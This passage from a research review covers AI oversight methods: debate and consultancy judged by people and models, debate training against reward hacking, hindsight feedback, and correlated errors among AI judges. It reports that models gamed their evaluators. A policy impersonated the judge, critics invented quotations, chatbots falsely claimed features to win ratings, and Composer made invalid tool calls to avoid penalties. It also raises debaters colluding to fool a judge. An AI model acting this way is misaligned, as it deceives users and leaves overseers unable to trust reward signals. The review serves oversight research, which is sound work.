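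Whether that trade improves accuracy depends on how often a lone consultant would be right. If that share is q, and judges respond to consultants as they did here, their accuracy is

84q + 37(1 − q),

which exceeds debate's 70% once q is above about 0.7. A user of a fairly reliable chatbot might therefore make more correct judgements without an opponent, while still accepting most of the chatbot's mistakes.

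Consultancy also gave judges misplaced confidence. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% under consultancy and 9.9% under debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, which is better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

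The two groups of judges were not fully comparable. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims, but they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. These differences could explain some of debate's advantage.

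### People who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having each participant take part in only one condition. They collected 507 human judgements on 10 scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft.

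Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether people have ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then judged a more specific pair of claims, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and lost interest. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they judged the specific claims again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

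The researchers balanced the judges so that about half began with the false general belief, removing some responses at random where one group was too large. This let them measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them, but it also means the starting accuracy is not an estimate of what the public knows.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
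| Average confidence before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |
| Judges who went from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Judges who went from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

Consultants changed more judges' minds than debaters did, but they moved judges toward the wrong answer about as often as toward the right one. One would expect this if people tend to believe whichever argument they hear, since half the consultants argued for a false claim. Debate corrected about as many judges as consultancy did and misled far fewer.

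The 16-point gain needs careful interpretation because the debate group happened to start below 50%, so even random answers after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. But random answers would also have made about half of the initially correct judges wrong, and only 4 of 38 switched to the wrong answer. The debate and consultancy groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 8, so this difference is less certain than the improvement within the debate group, which was significant (p = 0.028).

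Judges who began with a false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy after hearing both sides, so most of them still chose the wrong claim. Judges who began with a true belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

Another 89 judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim within the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for judges who answered about the debated claim. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that people had revised their wider belief, but the result was not significantly better than chance, and these judges could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points less accurate to 15 points more accurate than the other group.

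Judges who were confident after reading a debate were more likely to be right. Of all the judges who had read debates, including those who later joined group discussions, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right. A developer could therefore keep only the confident verdicts and collect more ratings for the rest, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

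### Combining several human verdicts

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people do better than one. After the judging was done, they sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest overall accuracy among the study's protocols for human judges. After the debate, the two voting methods differed by two groups out of 72.

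Voting helps only when individual judges are right more often than not. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

This gives about 61% for p = 57.6%, the accuracy after debate, but only 37% for p = 41.3%, the accuracy before it. Voting can therefore magnify a modest benefit from debate, but it would also magnify a false belief that most judges share.

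In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

### Weaker AI models as judges

The same debates gave AI judges little benefit and sometimes made them less accurate. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. It also fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop was not statistically significant.

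The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little to add. To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to keep to the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

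*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is consistent with this. In that experiment, a critic responded to a stronger model's answer, and no model had to defend a false answer it had been assigned. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Surface cues can still sway people who hear both sides of a debate. In a study with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation style shifted human verdicts in debates by about 9 percentage points (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

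### Helping a judge and training a model

The experiments with people all used debate as an aid to the judge. The debaters were models that had already been trained, and the researchers measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. The original proposal was to use debate for training, with the verdict serving as a reward that changes the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after such training a developer would keep only the model's first answer and drop the rest of the debate.

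The two uses require different things of the judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time, and that a judge without a critic accepts 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge is then right 84% of the time. An aggressive critic might lower these acceptance rates to 70% and 20%, which would make the judge right only 72% of the time. The critic would make the judge less accurate, but if the verdicts were used as a training signal, it would widen the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers from 35 to 50 points.

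For this reason, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may lie during training as long as the first answer improves, but a person who relies on the debate to decide what is true could not accept this.

Experiments that train models to debate have so far used AI judges. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates made an AI judge more accurate, while an earlier attempt had not improved accuracy significantly. The models Arnesen and colleagues trained had to defend an assigned answer, whereas a more recent experiment at Google DeepMind let the model write its own answers.

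### Debate training with an AI judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that experiment in a paper with the same title as the blog post. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces the human raters or the reward model with an AI judge.

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks were competition-style maths problems with known answers. The researchers used those answers to measure accuracy but hid them from training, to imitate tasks where nobody has an answer key. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

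In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique before voting. If the solution earned reward r, the critique earned 1 − r. The same network learned both roles, with a different prompt for each, and the judge could not see its private reasoning. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words.

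A third version rewarded the policy directly for matching the known answers, as an approximate upper limit.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

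Under the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily and accuracy peaked and then declined. Since

accepted errors − rejected correct answers = share accepted − accuracy,

a rising reward with falling accuracy means that the judge's mistakes increasingly favoured the policy. Under debate, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
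|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the AI judge and the known answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The baseline figure combines three runs and the debate figure combines four, but the known-answers figure comes from only one.

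Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they do not know when to stop training.

Part of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions, so at a given step the solutions had been under less optimisation pressure than in the baseline. This would delay reward hacking even if the critiques did nothing. But it does not obviously explain the higher peak, and accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training without the baseline's later decline.

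### The cues that the policy learned

The baseline policy learned to write solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic, with comments on how the evaluation was going. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and eventually almost all did. The policy also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate largely prevented these tricks, though the policy still took unjustified shortcuts.

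Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth of its size, the policy trained on known answers did much worse on new problems, but the policy trained on the judge's verdicts still earned much of its reward on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. This fits the idea that surface cues are more available than correctness.

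Asking the judge to compare two solutions, as human raters often do, did not solve the problem. The policy exploited this judge even faster than one that assessed a single solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps also failed, as accuracy peaked lower and declined more sharply.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding a critic gives the judge a second source of surface cues. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured verbosity. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the policy's accuracy collapsed in these early runs. Even short critiques began to include bold type, capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic" flaw, alongside genuine objections to skipped steps. The word limit restrained the critic but may also have prevented it from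 explaining subtle errors.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to exploit, and the critic began inventing quotations from the solutions. Letting the policy write a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. A rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge.

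Another test bears on the premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell. Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong quite well, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Being able to identify wrong answers was therefore not enough for the critic to persuade this judge, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

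Because the judge was an AI, none of this shows how people would respond to a critic trained to win them over. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose that people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. They do not expect people to judge the debates, since some tasks now run to millions of tokens. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, because two models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

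## Rating an answer after its consequences are known

People usually rate an answer before they act on it. If the answer is advice, the rating depends on how well they expect the advice to turn out, and the answer itself can influence that expectation. The thumbs-up ratings used in OpenAI's GPT-4o update were this kind of immediate feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting the rating later, once the evaluator has seen what the advice led to. Exposing people to real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate them.

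### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose a customer talks to a shop's chatbot and then decides what to buy. Let s be the true state of the world when the conversation ends, including what each product can do, and let z be the customer's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect from then on. It adds up the rewards at each later step and discounts a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues define

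foresight value = E_b[EU(s, z)]

hindsight value = E_W[EU(s, z)],

where E_b averages over the states that the customer believes possible, and E_W averages over the predictions of a world model, which simulates what happens next.

The customer's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the customer does. But it also determines the customer's beliefs b, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer too optimistic. If the world model doesn't see the conversation, praising a television doesn't change how good the simulated television is.

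### A television without the required feature

In one of the paper's test dialogues, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that two of them do, while one trained on hindsight feedback says that none does.

Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and at 0 if the customer buys nothing. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, which is at most 1. Suppose the false claim makes the customer think there is a 95% chance that a television is the cheapest 8K model and a 5% chance that it is unsuitable. The foresight value of the claim is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The honest answer is worth 0, because the customer leaves without a television. Once the customer has bought the television and found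 out its resolution, the false claim is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

If the customer's choices between the chatbots follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as rewards, the dishonest chatbot wins 71% of comparisons before the purchase and 27% afterwards. The drop occurs because the purchase reveals the error, not because the customer has become better at spotting false claims in a conversation.

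### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches an ideal as the evaluator sees more of the consequences. They assume that the reward at every step lies between r_min and r_max, that γ is below 1, and that the two outcomes under comparison start from the same information. The evaluator must also be "Boltzmann-rational", which means choosing by the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in utility multiplied by a constant β. If the true difference is D and the evaluator sees N steps, the probability of choosing the first outcome lies within

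σ(β(D ± e)), with e = γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With rewards between −1 and 1, the evaluator has to watch about 50 steps for the error e to fall below 0.1 if γ is 0.9, but about 750 if γ is 0.99, because a higher γ gives more weight to the distant future.

The theorem bounds only the error from stopping too early and does not account for a simulator that predicts the wrong outcome. The case for simulated consequences therefore depends on a separate argument, that a chatbot's wording cannot influence them.

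### Training on simulated customers

The researchers built three tasks in which a chatbot advises a customer on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation covers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer must ask about them.

Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It compared the service of two chatbots, either right after the conversations or after receiving information about the outcomes of its purchases. This information was limited under "partial hindsight" and complete under "oracle hindsight". Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

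The method the paper calls RLHF therefore used an AI's ratings in place of human ones. To check this substitute, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI's preference every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 75%.

The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained them with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises a reward model's score, and with DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a reward model. These are the shopping results for Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

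| Training | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet nearly all of them gave the top rating. A company that selected chatbots by satisfaction would have picked the worst of the four. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, while hindsight feedback improved utility.

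Some of the effect carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, Llama 3's accuracy at recognising made-up answers in HaluEval, a hallucination test, fell from 57% to 50% with immediate feedback but was 58% with hindsight feedback. *Machine Bullshit* found more misleading language after RLHF, but it tested the models that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate feedback, so the two papers are not independent evidence about such training.

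### What people thought after the purchase

The human study involved 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. Participants needed a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price. They saw answers written in advance by one of two versions of Llama 3, trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product had the feature, everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices determined the regret rate.

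| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In a survey at the end of the conversation, the two chatbots would have scored about equally well. People's first ratings correlated significantly with the real utility of their choices for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). The ratings that developers normally collect therefore contained little information about whether that chatbot's advice was good.

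The differences in utility and later ratings are large, with p-values around 4 × 10⁻⁸, but these were calculated as if participants were independent, even though they shared only ten scenarios. Participants also shopped to meet a requirement they were assigned and had no money at stake. The study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show whether training the chatbot made people more likely to accept false claims.

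### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator may share the chatbot's errors, especially if both are the same model. Liang and colleagues tested this by having Llama 2 7B simulate the outcomes of its own advice. With PPO, real utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the much larger simulator. The uncertainty in the two figures is large enough to explain the gap. The weaker simulator still gave far better results than immediate feedback.

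However, a table of features determines whether a purchase in these tasks was suitable, so the outcome is probably easy to predict. The consequences of medical or financial advice are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations may need more adaptive simulation.

They also argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it tells the user. That is true of how the chatbot words its answer, but not of what it recommends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two investments have real utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the simulator predicts 0.6 and 0.8. Hindsight training would reward the chatbot for recommending the second investment, which is worse. If the chatbot and the simulator are the same model, the chatbot may already overrate that investment, and the simulated outcome would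 confirm its mistake.

### Users who never find out

Feedback about a purchase can be accurate and still omit a better option that the customer didn't know about. In one failure from the paper, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentions only one such dishwasher, for $950, although another costs $770. The customer buys the expensive one, finds that its racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. By the paper's measure, the purchase is worth 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. Partial hindsight does not reward the chatbot for mentioning the cheaper one.

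False beliefs can be even harder for users to discover. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In rare cases, the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of the AI, or had acted on its advice against their own values. Users rated conversations with signs of such actions much lower than average, but rated those with signs of false beliefs higher than average.

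In another sample, Sharma and colleagues described about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions, and most kept believing them even after financial losses or damaged relationships. The contrast in ratings is partly a result of how the cases were selected, because expressions of regret helped the researchers identify the harmful actions. But it shows that bad consequences don't always lead to bad ratings, since a user must also connect them with the answer.

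People can learn from outcomes when the connection to the answer is clear. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answer after each question adjusted their reliance on an AI to its accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that this feedback often comes late for financial, dietary or career questions, and may never come for historical, interpersonal or political ones.

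### Training on real outcomes

Some developers already train models on what users do after receiving an answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, from users' responses as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, edits by the updated model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than computers.

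Training on real outcomes did not prevent reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. An undetected bug is harder to correct this way, since code can stay in a project because nobody has noticed the bug, just as a wrong program can pass a few simple tests that don't reveal its error.

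Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues want to keep training each version on its own data, because data from older versions makes it easier to over-optimise the reward. If an outcome took two weeks to arrive, up to 67 newer versions could have followed the one that gave the answer.

Developers often use an earlier signal when the outcome they care about is rare or slow. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write advertisements that people would click on. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, it raised click-through rates by 6.7% over a model trained to imitate good advertisements. Clicks stood in for purchases, which were too sparse to use. But people click because of what the advertisement leads them to expect, so clicks still depend on foresight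 even though they are real behaviour.

Meta's chatbot developers made a similar compromise. Han and colleagues chose the "Love" reaction partly because it predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active. The researchers warn that retention can be much more difficult to model. The correlation came from users of an earlier chatbot and may not hold for one that has learned to say goodbye to get more Love reactions.

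Forecasting avoids these substitutes because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. No rater judges them, so confident wording cannot raise the reward. The system in *FutureWorld* (2026) stores a model's predictions, matches each one with the outcome when the event resolves, and updates the model daily. Three open models trained this way improved at prediction. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports better accuracy and calibration after training on resolved events, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that its method outperformed leading reasoning models on both measures.

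### Did the advice cause the outcome?

A forecast usually doesn't change the event it predicts, whereas advice is meant to change what a person does. Nobody sees what would have happened with different advice, so even an accurate later rating may credit the chatbot with something it did not cause.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether people act on a chatbot's advice, using 2,302 participants in the UK. One group spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, and 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

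People who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large in the control group, where any advice concerned hobbies. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change, or more inclined to report improvement. Overall, discussing a personal problem made no detectable difference to long-term well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. A developer who trained on these delayed ratings might therefore credit the advice with an effect it may not have had.

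Randomized studies can also show that a benefit is short-lived. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), users' mood was 2.5 percentage points better with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it. The advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and psychosocial health did not improve.

A developer could use such trials for training by randomly assigning people to different versions of a model and rewarding the version whose users did better. This would be expensive. Luettgau and colleagues needed more than 2,000 people to compare a few styles of advice with a hobby chat, while Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons of individual conversations for each task. The developer could learn from such a trial which version helps people more, but would learn little about which of its answers were responsible.

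## Using AI judges and panels in place of human raters

AI judges don't get tired or rushed, and they can reread the instructions for every answer. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared how consistently three frontier models and three human annotators labelled conversations by type of harm. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators on all three categories tested. As a shortcut, some annotators had filed conversations under a related category instead of checking them against the definition.

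AI judges on a panel can all agree and still be wrong. Replacing human raters with AI judges removes human haste, but it keeps the rater and the model from relying on the same surface cues only if the judge makes different mistakes from the model it judges.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

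(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the sum of p₁(o)p₂(o) over the options o, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give each option. The researchers averaged this over all questions. If every question has m options, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option. The second term is the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option. For two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5.

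The researchers had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

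Shared false beliefs, rather than favouritism, could explain this. A judge without an answer key may compare each answer with the one it would have given, and so give credit to a model that makes the same mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish this from a preference for writing similar to the judge's own. If shared beliefs are the cause, hiding which model wrote an answer would not help.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The models are now old, and the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests.

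As models improve, their errors can become more correlated even while they share fewer errors in total, because each model makes fewer errors. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 40% of the time with an error correlation of 0.3, and two strong models are each wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.6. The weak models are both wrong at once on 23% of questions, and the strong models on only 6%. But when the first model in a pair is wrong, the second is right 42% of the time in the weak pair and 36% of the time in the strong pair. The strong pair is safer overall, but its second model is less useful as a check on the first.

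Differences between models can also help when one trains on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that could already do the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most where the two models had been least alike. They also learned to answer some questions that the smaller models got right but that the larger models still got wrong when trained on the true answers instead.

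### Choosing a judge from another family

Developers could try to avoid shared mistakes by using a judge from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdict from its yes-or-no output and from mass-mean and logistic probes on its internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a classifier fitted to those activations.

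| Probe | Error correlation, same family → different families | False claims both accepted, same family → different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

Models from different families made less similar mistakes, but pairing them barely changed how many false claims got past both models. By the shared-error formula, about half of this overlap was due to chance and half to correlation. Pairing different families reduces only the half due to correlation.

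Two of the five families had only one model each, so these models could appear only in mixed pairs. Because they were less accurate than average, they made mixed pairs look worse. Among the other three families, error rates with the mass-mean probe were about 21% for both kinds of pair, and mixing families lowered the correlation by 0.07. Under the formula, this drop corresponds to a decrease of 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 1.2 percentage points. The measured part due to correlation fell by about that much, from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the part due to chance rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%.

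Depending on the pair, both judges accepted between 0.5% and 29% of false claims, so testing a particular pair is much more informative than knowing which companies made the judges.

Accuracy made a larger difference. When the researchers adjusted the models' outputs to label claims "true" as often as the mass-mean probes did, pairs of outputs accepted 13.3% of false claims, while pairs of probes accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the part expected by chance, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors, so reading the models' internal states did not provide a more independent second judgment.

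### A check that needs no answer key

These measurements require someone to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works without that knowledge. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and shows them to the models separately. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

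Two models accept the same false claim at least as often as they both accept both claims in a pair. Suppose they examine 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues call these "shared flips" and prove that they can't be counted from verdicts alone. Swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any of the models' answers. The check is therefore least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves. A result of zero could mean that two models share no errors, or that they are consistently wrong together.

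Some models are biased toward answering yes, which makes contradictions more common. With this bias removed, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it found 5% to 77%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the outputs on which two models agreed were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. The guarantee also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or none.

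### Asking a jury

Developers can also have several judges vote. In a jury of copies of one model, each copy generates its verdict separately, so chance differences between them could in principle cancel out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested such juries on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to be hard to judge. The correlation between copies' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

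The audit predicts a jury's accuracy by giving each item its own probability q that a copy of the judge gets it right. Across items, q follows a beta distribution whose mean is p, the accuracy of a single judge. If the error correlation is zero, q equals p on every item, and more votes average out random mistakes. If the correlation is near one, q is close to either 0 or 1, so nearly all the copies are right on some items and nearly all are wrong on the others.

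For a judge that is right 68% of the time, five independent votes would raise accuracy to 81%. Under the audit's model, a correlation of either 0.7 or 0.95 leaves accuracy at about 68%. The model's predictions were typically within 1 percentage point of the juries' real accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. If the votes had been independent, adding more would have lowered its accuracy, because the judge was right less than half the time.

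Juries of different models also fell short of what independent votes would achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall for nine judges from seven families. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The nine judges' average correlation was 0.39 on the main task, which gives 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

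| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task on other sentences (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did better than the panel on three tasks and almost as well on the fourth, though finding that judge requires known answers. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

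Mixing judges from different model families again helped little. Judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

For the first three tasks, the "correct" label was the majority view of 100 annotators, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew labels from each item's pooled responses, which ignores the habits of individual annotators, and because the same annotators determined which label counted as correct.

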